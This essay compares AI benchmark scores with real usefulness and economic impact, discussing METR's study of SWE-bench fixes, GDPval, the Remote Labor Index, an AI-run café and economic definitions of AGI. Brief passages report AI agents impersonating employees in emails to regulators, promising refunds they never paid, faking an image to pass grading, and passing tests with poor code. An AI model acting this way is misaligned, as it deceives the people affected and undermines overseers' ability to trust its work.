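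METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each fix, and mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had accepted all 47 at the time, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR treats the difference as noise in human judgment and divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to correct for it. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

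Averaged over the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the automatic grader. Maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or about 32% after the adjustment. The adjusted gap is 24 percentage points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests.

METR's error margins understate the uncertainty in the adjustment because they don't include the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 human fixes, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would then be between about 18 and 30 points, which is large either way. METR also got similar results when it counted a fix as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

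Maintainers rejected fixes for poor style, for breaking other parts of the program, and sometimes for not solving the reported problem. Test scores and acceptance didn't always improve together. Claude Opus 4 passed the grader on 60 of the 95 tasks, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. On many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them with bad code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was better.

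METR found some sign that the gap is growing, as Goodhart's law would predict, but the data are too weak to establish a trend. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

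The study helped the models by having maintainers ignore the lack of new tests, which they would normally require, but it gave the models only one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Much stronger models have come out since Sonnet 4.5, so the measured gap is probably out of date.

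### How jobs differ from test items

METR changed only the way fixes were graded. A programmer's job differs from SWE-bench Verified in several other ways, and other jobs differ from their benchmarks in similar ways.

| | A task in SWE-bench Verified | A programmer's job |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a written bug report that doesn't change | often vague, and may change during the work |
| Context | the report and the code | also old discussions and colleagues' knowledge |
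| Other people | none | customers, reviewers and colleagues |
| Duration | usually under an hour | months or years on the same code |
| Mistakes | each costs one task's marks | one may cost more than many successes earn |
| Grading | automatic tests | people, who may disagree |

Lee makes several of these points about workplaces in general, where the task itself may be unclear. Missing context also helps explain the unfair tasks in coding benchmarks. OpenAI notes that the original bug reports were often part of long conversations between programmers.

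Small error rates compound over long projects. If a project has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the project without a mistake only 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. In a real job, a colleague might catch an error at step 3, so working with other people can make a task easier for AI as well as harder.

When mistakes are expensive, a small difference in scores can determine whether a model is worth using. Suppose a company uses a model to process 1,000 invoices, saving $5 on each correct one and losing $200 on each error. At 95% accuracy, it saves $4,750 but loses $10,000, a net loss of $5,250. At 98%, it saves $4,900 and loses $4,000, a net gain of $900. A rise from 70% to 90% is a bigger improvement, but the company would still lose money unless somebody checked the model's work.

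Replacing automatic tests with human judgment is expensive, and AI judges can only partly solve that problem. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Statisticians can correct for this bias with some human ratings. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction improves precision no more than doubling the number of human ratings would, so 300 expert reviews could give at most the precision of 600.

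Burnham's favourite attempt to combine all these features is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), he expects more projects like it, though perhaps as repeated case studies instead of traditional benchmarks. Each café has its own customers, staff and bad weeks, so comparing two models would take many cafés or a long time. He also reports that Epoch AI's polling found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

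### Yao's "second half"

Shunyu Yao, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, thinks the way people evaluate AI has become a bigger obstacle than the way they train it. In *The Second Half*, Yao (2025), then a researcher at OpenAI, divides the history of AI into two halves. In the first, researchers earned recognition mainly for new methods. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has over 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation contest that served as its main benchmark has about 1,300.

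According to Yao, researchers now have a general recipe that combines language models, reasoning and reinforcement learning, and it works for programming, olympiad mathematics and answering long questions. If the recipe can also solve the next hard test without any new idea, making tests harder won't do much to make AI more useful. Yao argues that people should instead ask what they want AI to do and how to measure real progress, and that "evaluation becomes more important than training".

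He criticises benchmark makers for usually having a model work alone from start to finish, although a real assistant can consult the user along the way. He also objects that they run each task separately and average the results, whereas people do tasks one after another and get better as they learn. The average therefore doesn't show whether a model would improve with experience.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench offers some support for this criticism. In it, a model plays the same long, strategic board game repeatedly, so it has a chance to learn from experience. As of August 2026, models played reasonably well from the start but improved little, if at all, with repetition. Ordinary tests of separate tasks can't reveal this weakness, which would matter a great deal in a job.

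Yao's broader claim is harder to support. Citation counts measure what researchers admired, so they don't show what prevents AI from being useful. Poor evaluation may be only one cause of the gap, along with unreliable models and companies that take years to change how they work. Developers also have targets other than public benchmarks. The better code from Sonnet 4.5 suggests that Anthropic was already improving something that SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure.

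Choosing what to measure is still difficult. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to create meaningful benchmarks.

### What scores do predict

Models' scores on very different tests are highly correlated, which is why the Epoch Capabilities Index works. We would expect those scores to be mostly unrelated if a high score showed only that a model had mastered one test. Burnham suggests the correlation could arise because models have a general ability, or because developers simply collect training data for many fields at once.

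Some results suggest that models' abilities extend beyond what they were trained on. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, even though their developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also do nearly as well on MirrorCode when writing in less common programming languages as in popular ones. But both tasks have clear rules and checkable answers, so these results don't show that the ability extends to vague or disputed work.

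High correlations between tests are also mixed evidence for construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of one ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and that the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Suppose two mathematics tests have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and with a law test. The mathematics tests agree, but these correlations don't show that they measure mathematics in particular. The tests would still help someone choose a good all-round model.

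In METR's study of five models, the automatic score rose by about 28 points a year, while the adjusted acceptance rate, which was measured outside the test, rose by nearly 20. A company relying on the scores would have been right to expect newer, higher-scoring models to write acceptable code more often, but it would have overestimated how often they did.

Burnham and Adamczewski disagree about how significant such successes are. Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much bigger effects on the economy and society than there were when models scored around 50%. He suspects that something about long, complex work is inherently hard to capture in a benchmark.

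Burnham replies that people expected too much, and gives the example of Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Models' success on them didn't quickly transform the world, but it showed that computers had overcome a major obstacle to using language flexibly. On this view, a high score can be good evidence that one obstacle is gone, while others still prevent the model from doing a whole job. This fits the evidence better than treating the score as either proof of ability or meaningless.

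### Rankings and absolute scores

Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that their rankings can be reliable even when the scores aren't. He writes that rankings "replicate to a surprising degree", while accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. His best evidence is ImageNot, an image recognition dataset that researchers deliberately made as different as possible from ImageNet, apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

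That experiment compared model designs that were all trained on the same data. Developers of language models use different data and mostly keep it secret, so a model may rank higher because its training resembled the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for an exam. He says the old stability of rankings doesn't extend to language model benchmarks that combine many tasks.

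Combining tests creates a further problem, which Hardt compares to voting. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tests. Model A beats model B on two of them, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models, C and D, then join the leaderboard:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
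| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores instead of the ranks would prevent this, but tests with widely spread scores would then count for more.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, deal with unequal preparation by giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. Without this step, benchmarks often rank models in contradictory ways, even when meant to measure similar skills. The researchers found that the extra training made rankings agree better across 24 benchmarks and 61 models. The method measures a model's potential, which is useful to researchers who plan to train it further. A customer who will use the model as sold may care more about its score without the extra training, even if earlier preparation for the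 benchmark raised that score.

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't tell that customer whether the best model was good enough. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* describes interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) with people who had used benchmarks or decided against them. They all used benchmarks to compare models, and academics considered them suitable for tracking research progress. But people making product or policy decisions often found the scores inadequate, even when their own organisation had built the test for that task.

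## Tests built from paid work

Paid-work tests are a compromise between exam questions and economic statistics. Researchers collect tasks that people do for money, give them to a model, and have people who know the work judge the results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) justifies this approach by noting that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Figures on adoption and growth therefore lag behind what a technology can do, but researchers can test a model as soon as it exists.

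A high score on such a test still isn't an economic impact, because nobody buys the model's work and no company's costs change when a model passes. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that the name GDPval comes from gross domestic product, but the test measures the quality of individual pieces of work.

### GDPval

To choose the tasks, OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. In each, it looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight. OpenAI used GPT-4o to classify tasks as digital or not. The selection produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

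Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the expert's finished work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model gets an Excel price list and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and half take four hours or less.

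For the published scores, OpenAI used 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. A grader from the same occupation saw the request and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by the human expert, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok's work occasionally included its name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

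The main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader considered the model's work at least as good as the expert's. Because ties count, a model as good as the expert would score above 50% if there were any ties. For example, if two equally good professionals tied on 20% of tasks and split the rest evenly, each would win 40% and have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 47.6%, so it lost more often than it won. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of the time, according to the news site CoinGeek.

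Many of the early losses had fairly trivial causes. GPT-5 followed instructions and calculated well but lost mainly on formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a longer prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

Scores rose quickly after that. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, a win-or-tie rate of 74%. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

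### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI took nearly the opposite approach. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly on the online marketplace Upwork, for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, including some from other sources. Each includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features from photographs. The original work took an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633 per project, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

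The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work in teams or with clients, and jobs whose results take months to appear, such as search engine optimisation. They also left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as the server side of a website. The remaining projects are largely design, animation, architecture, audio and other work people can look at or listen to.

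Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job, using the freelancer's version as the standard. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

At launch in October 2025, an agent called Manus had the best rate, 2.5%, or about six projects. These paid less than average, so Manus "earned" only 1.2% of the available money ($1,720 of $143,991). Across all the agents, evaluators judged 45.6% of the deliverables poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files. One common fault was a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

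Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best rate as of July 2026, at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for the same result, a difference of about one project.

Part of this rise comes from a better test setup. The newer models had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. Fable 5 costs more to run, so it had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no margins of error, but Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 18 projects, which is too large to be due to chance. The order at launch was much less certain, since Manus in first place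 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in last were only about four projects apart.

### Why the launch scores were so far apart

GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on 38.8% of GDPval comparisons and 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects. The two tests were published within weeks of each other.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Source | written by experts for the test | existing projects, mostly by freelancers |
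| Typical output | documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Average value | $391 | $633 |
| GPT-5 at launch | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

The most important reason for the gap is probably that the two tests ask for very different kinds of output. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that AI models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. A language model can write most of an insurance report directly, but to animate earbuds it has to operate professional software and judge whether the result looks right.

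In the first Remote Labor Index runs, agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. Programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktop they were given, so the agents had to use less capable alternatives. Better tools alone wouldn't have closed the gap with human workers, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the testers extended the time limit and installed more programs.

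Brand and Burnham also mention that the projects take people longer. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models didn't succeed less often on projects that take people longer, so METR's time horizons wouldn't work there. Models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. So length alone explains less of the gap than the averages suggest.

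Real projects may also contain awkward details an expert wouldn't think to put into an invented task, though nobody has measured how much difference this makes. The grading probably matters less, since both tests compare the model's work with a professional's. Neither percentage is the share of all paid work that AI can do, since mixing the two sets of tasks in different proportions could produce almost any score in between.

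### When using a model saves time

Suppose a professional lets a model try each task, checks the result, and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. If the model's own running time is negligible, the professional can expect to spend

expected hours = review time + (1 − success rate) × human time

For a task that takes 7 hours to do and 1.5 hours to review, the results are:

| Success rate | Expected hours | Compared with working alone |
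|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 0.8 hours lost |
| 20% | 7.1 | 0.1 hours lost |
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.0 hours saved |
| 85% | 2.6 | 4.4 hours saved |
| 100% | 1.5 | 5.5 hours saved |

Using the model saves the professional time only if its success rate exceeds review time divided by human time, here about 21%. A model could therefore improve from 5% to 20% and still not save any time. Even a perfect model can't make the professional more than 4.7 times as fast unless checking its work takes less than 1.5 hours.

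Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation with measured times. On average, professionals took 404 minutes to complete a task and graders took 109 minutes to review one, which puts the threshold at 27%. The table gives the speed relative to a professional working alone, so a number below 1 means the model slows the work down.

| Model | Success rate used | Model's speed alone | With review, one attempt | With review, repeated attempts |
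|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced its files 90 times as fast as a person, but the time spent on review and rework cut the overall speed gain to 12%. Asking a model again after a failure, like asking it the first time, helps only if the attempt saves the professional more time on average than it takes to review. GPT-4o's attempts don't, so each retry makes the work take longer on average.

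Patwardhan and colleagues think the calculation is too harsh on the models, because a professional would improve the instructions after a failure and get quicker at checking. They also left out the time it would take to review a human's work. But the last column assumes every new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is too generous for tasks a model always fails.

The 21% threshold also matters less to people who know what a model is good at, because the model can be useful to them before its overall score gets that high. An overall success rate of 20% could mean 80% on a quarter of the tasks and zero on the rest. A professional who used the model only on that quarter would need 2.9 hours for each of those tasks instead of 7, and an average of about 6 hours per task across the whole set.

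Different tasks will also pass their thresholds at different times. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found that models mostly improve gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. If so, time savings should also build gradually across the economy, even though each task has a sharp break-even point.

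To save a client money, a model must also complete enough work to cover its running costs. Fable 5's success rate on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8%, so a client who gave it every project would avoid about $100 in freelance fees per project on average, assuming the projects it completed were of average price. That is less than the model's maximum budget of $150. Most runs stayed within their budgets, so the real cost was lower, but someone would also have to check the work.

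### Letting an agent earn money or run a business

SWE-Lancer, another OpenAI benchmark, expresses its score in dollars. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of such tests, describes it as a set of more than 1,400 freelance programming jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. In some jobs, a model writes code that must pass tests engineers have checked three times. In others, it acts as the manager and has to choose the same proposal the real manager chose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs, for notional earnings of about $403,000.

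No money changed hands, so the score is an ordinary success rate weighted by price. The weighting gives important jobs more influence, but it makes the score depend on a few large ones. The most expensive job was worth up to $32,000, as much as 640 repairs at $50 each.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, tests whether an AI agent can keep a simple business, a simulated vending machine, going for a long time. *The Agent Board* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, gives the length of these runs as more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each step is easy, so failures are good evidence that the agent has trouble staying consistent. *Vending-Bench* reports that performance often got worse as a run went on. Researchers can repeat the simulation under the same conditions, which they can't do with a real shop.

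Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since moved to testing agents in real businesses, with what it calls "real tools and real money" (quoted in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*). In April 2026 it opened Andon Café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona hires staff, orders supplies and decides how the café operates, and human baristas make the coffee.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. That figure doesn't account for costs. UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* puts sales since the opening at over $5,700 and the starting budget at more than $21,000, much of which was spent on setup. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona's mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested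 cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. More seriously, PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

A single business can show that an AI agent is able to do something. Mona, an Andon Labs agent, found baristas and opened a café that sold coffee, which no exam question could have shown it could do. A business can also reveal problems that a test designer wouldn't have thought to include. An earlier Andon Labs agent that ran a vending machine promised customers refunds and never paid them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

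Andon Labs' café can't show how often an agent would succeed, or whether the agent caused the success. News coverage may have brought in customers who would have ignored an ordinary café. There is also no similar café under a human manager to compare it with, though Andon Labs calls it a "controlled experiment". Mona's baristas stopped at least one bad decision, although Petersson told Fortune (2026) that agents now run real businesses without any human decision-makers.

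Suppose similar cafés' monthly profits typically differ from the average by $3,000, and cafés run by one model earn $1,000 a month more on average than cafés run by another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 140 cafés for each model. A benchmark of 280 cafés is unlikely, so real businesses like these are more useful for finding unexpected problems, which researchers can then study in simulations.

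### Objections and replies

The tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come with everything the model needs, unlike tasks in most jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of GDPval and tested its effect by cutting their prompts to 42% of the original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers plan to make later versions of GDPval more interactive.

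Brand and Burnham think the objection applies less to the Remote Labor Index, since freelancers usually work with little context beyond the brief. They also point to APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks in which the relevant files are mixed in with duplicates and unrelated projects. The best model scored 30% on it in February 2026. But the test's makers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the messier files can't be the only reason for the lower score.

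Even perfect scores on these tests wouldn't mean that AI could take over the jobs. Brand and Burnham expect that workers would delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, similarly said that the economic value comes from AI "as a complement to workers". Both tests can still support the more modest conclusion that AI can help workers do their jobs.

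Graders also disagree about what good work is. On GDPval, two human experts agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task, which makes the average more stable but doesn't stop random grading mistakes from lowering very high scores. Two graders would agree about 71% of the time if each independently picked the better piece of work about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of comparisons. Ties would raise its win-or-tie rate, and graders probably make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is large. Even so, GPT-5.5's 84.9% may be closer to the highest score achievable in practice than it looks.

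Graders on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it sounds, because almost all of the AI's attempts failed. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

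Replacing human graders with AI would make the results less reliable. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge to match human decisions on older models, then tested it on newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for comparing them.

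Like SWE-bench Verified, both tests also count a dangerous mistake the same as a minor one. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often rated the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and they preferred it in 23% of ratings. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including roughly 3% for catastrophic errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

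If 3% of losses are catastrophic and GPT-5 loses 61% of comparisons, it fails catastrophically on about one task in 55. If nobody caught these errors and each cost $20,000, they would cost an average of about $366 per task. Having a professional do the average task costs $361, so the model would save nothing. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that their estimates of savings leave out such costs. A hospital and an advertising agency could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

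These tests can also saturate. Scores on GDPval rose from 47.6% to 84.9% within months, and some of its tasks become easier over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a newer model can look up what happened. OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch tables for GPT-6 Astra without giving a reason. It listed other work tests instead, including AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4%.

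Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit, because testers can replace the human's work with a strong model's and keep comparing. Artificial Analysis already compares models with one another on the public tasks, using an AI judge, and ranks them by Elo, a rating system from chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 led Fable 5 by over 100 points. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Comparing models only with one another lets testers keep ranking them, but it gives up the comparison with a professional, which was the main reason to build the test from paid work.

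Newer work tests start with more room for improvement, but they may not separate the best models either. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard covers 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Its top six models, from five developers, pass between 41% and 46% of the tasks. That difference of six tasks is too small to rank the models reliably, even though each still fails more than half of the tasks.

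## The argument for economic impact as the measure

A paid-work test stops before a customer decides whether to buy. Measuring economic impact requires waiting to see what customers do and what changes as a result. People proposed economic measures for AI years before Pachocki did, usually to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do roughly anything a person can. The best-known proposals measure quite different things.

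### Four economic criteria

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is most naturally read as a definition by ability. Economics only determines which tasks count, as in GDPval, so a system could qualify before its release, without having earned anything. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans". In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats the economic definition as a retreat from this broader one, which he dates to February 2023, but the charter is about five years older than that.

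OpenAI and its backer Microsoft needed a more concrete definition of AGI for their contract, because Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's report on an undisclosed agreement from 2023. Under that agreement, AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The wording leaves it unclear whether OpenAI had to earn the money or only be able to. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so any claim to have met the profit condition before then would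 have rested on a forecast.

The two companies later moved away from this approach. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified that it had reached AGI. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Quartz (2026) takes this to mean that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in force. Microsoft's stated reason was greater predictability. Both companies had a great deal of money at stake and chose a fixed end date over a test for AGI, though this doesn't prove that profit is a bad measure of AI.

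Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing whether a single AI agent can turn $100,000 into $1 million. The agent would have to invent a product, find a manufacturer and sell the product online, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years. In January 2026 he still described passing the test as a milestone to watch for, and he specified that the agent must make the money "legally" (Agarwal, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, 2026).

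His test measures the return on one investment, which depends heavily on luck. An agent that bet its $100,000 at fair odds of nine to one would end up with $1 million one time in ten, and a risky product launch may be similar. If ten agents with no business skill each had a 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 65% of the time. Four or more would pass only about 1% of the time, so several successes would be much better evidence of skill than one.

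The fourth criterion is economic growth. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed it in *Satya Nadella*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to announce that they had reached AGI, and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. In the same answer he mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries, so the exact figure isn't important to him. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in about 7 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

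| Criterion | What it measures | What could satisfy it misleadingly | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | ability at paid work | a system that does well only in trials | abilities nobody pays for |
| Microsoft–OpenAI contract | ability and profit | an optimistic profit forecast | a better system in a price war |
| Suleyman's test | return on one investment | a lucky agent | a model that is good at science but bad at retail |
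| Nadella's benchmark | growth of the world economy | growth from other causes | AI that transforms a single industry |

The contract's profit threshold of $100 billion is a tenth of one percent of a year's world output, which Patel puts at about $100 trillion. OpenAI could have met the threshold without visibly changing world growth.

### From capability to effects

Anyone who prefers these criteria to test scores needs an argument along the following lines:

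1. An AI model's capability matters because of what it changes in the world.
2. Buyers judge a model's quality carefully because they are spending their own money.
3. Developers can't easily fake an effect on a whole economy.
4. Economic impact is therefore a better measure of advanced AI than test scores.

The first premise explains why most people care about capability. But a model can have large effects that economic figures leave out or count in the wrong direction. Suppose a model's largest effect is to help criminals break into hospital computers. The hospitals hire consultants and replace their equipment, and this spending counts towards GDP. GDP could then rise even though almost everyone is worse off.

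Disasters that a model prevents are even harder to count. If a country has a 2% chance each year of a blackout that would cost $50 billion, and a model that finds faults in the grid halves that chance, the model is worth $500 million a year on average. But in 98 years out of 100 there would have been no blackout without the model, so the country's accounts would look the same either way. Economists could include both cases in an estimate of welfare, but they would first have to estimate what would have happened without the model. For the blackout, they would need to know how well the model finds faults, which is one of its capabilities.

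We also cannot list the important effects of AI in advance. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people predicted had not happened.

The premise also doesn't address timing. A hospital that wants to know whether a new model could help attackers needs the answer before an attack, when the model hasn't had any impact yet.

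### What buyers' money reveals

The second premise is stronger. A company that uses a model for months learns what paid-work tests leave out, such as the time its staff spend checking the output, the context the model lacks, and the rare expensive mistakes. If the model processes invoices with 95% accuracy but still loses the company money, the company will probably notice and cancel, even if it doesn't know which ability the model lacks.

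This argument applies mainly to renewals. When companies first buy a model, they often do so because they worry about falling behind competitors or because of published benchmark scores, and in the second case their spending isn't independent of the tests it is supposed to replace. Some customers can't judge quality even after they have paid. For example, a client may never find out that a contract is flawed. The buyer may also be an executive who never uses the product.

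Even if every buyer judged perfectly, a purchase would only show that the model was worth at least its price. Suppose people use a model 100 million times a month at $1 each. The developer then cuts the price by 90% and use triples:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per use | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Uses per month | 100 million | 300 million |
| Revenue | $100 million | $30 million |

Revenue has fallen by 70%, but the model is just as capable and people use it more. Existing users save $90 million a month. The 200 million new uses are each worth between 10 cents and $1, so if their values are spread evenly across that range, they give users another $90 million in benefit after subtracting what they pay. Users are therefore $180 million a month better off, even though a measure based on revenue would show a steep decline.

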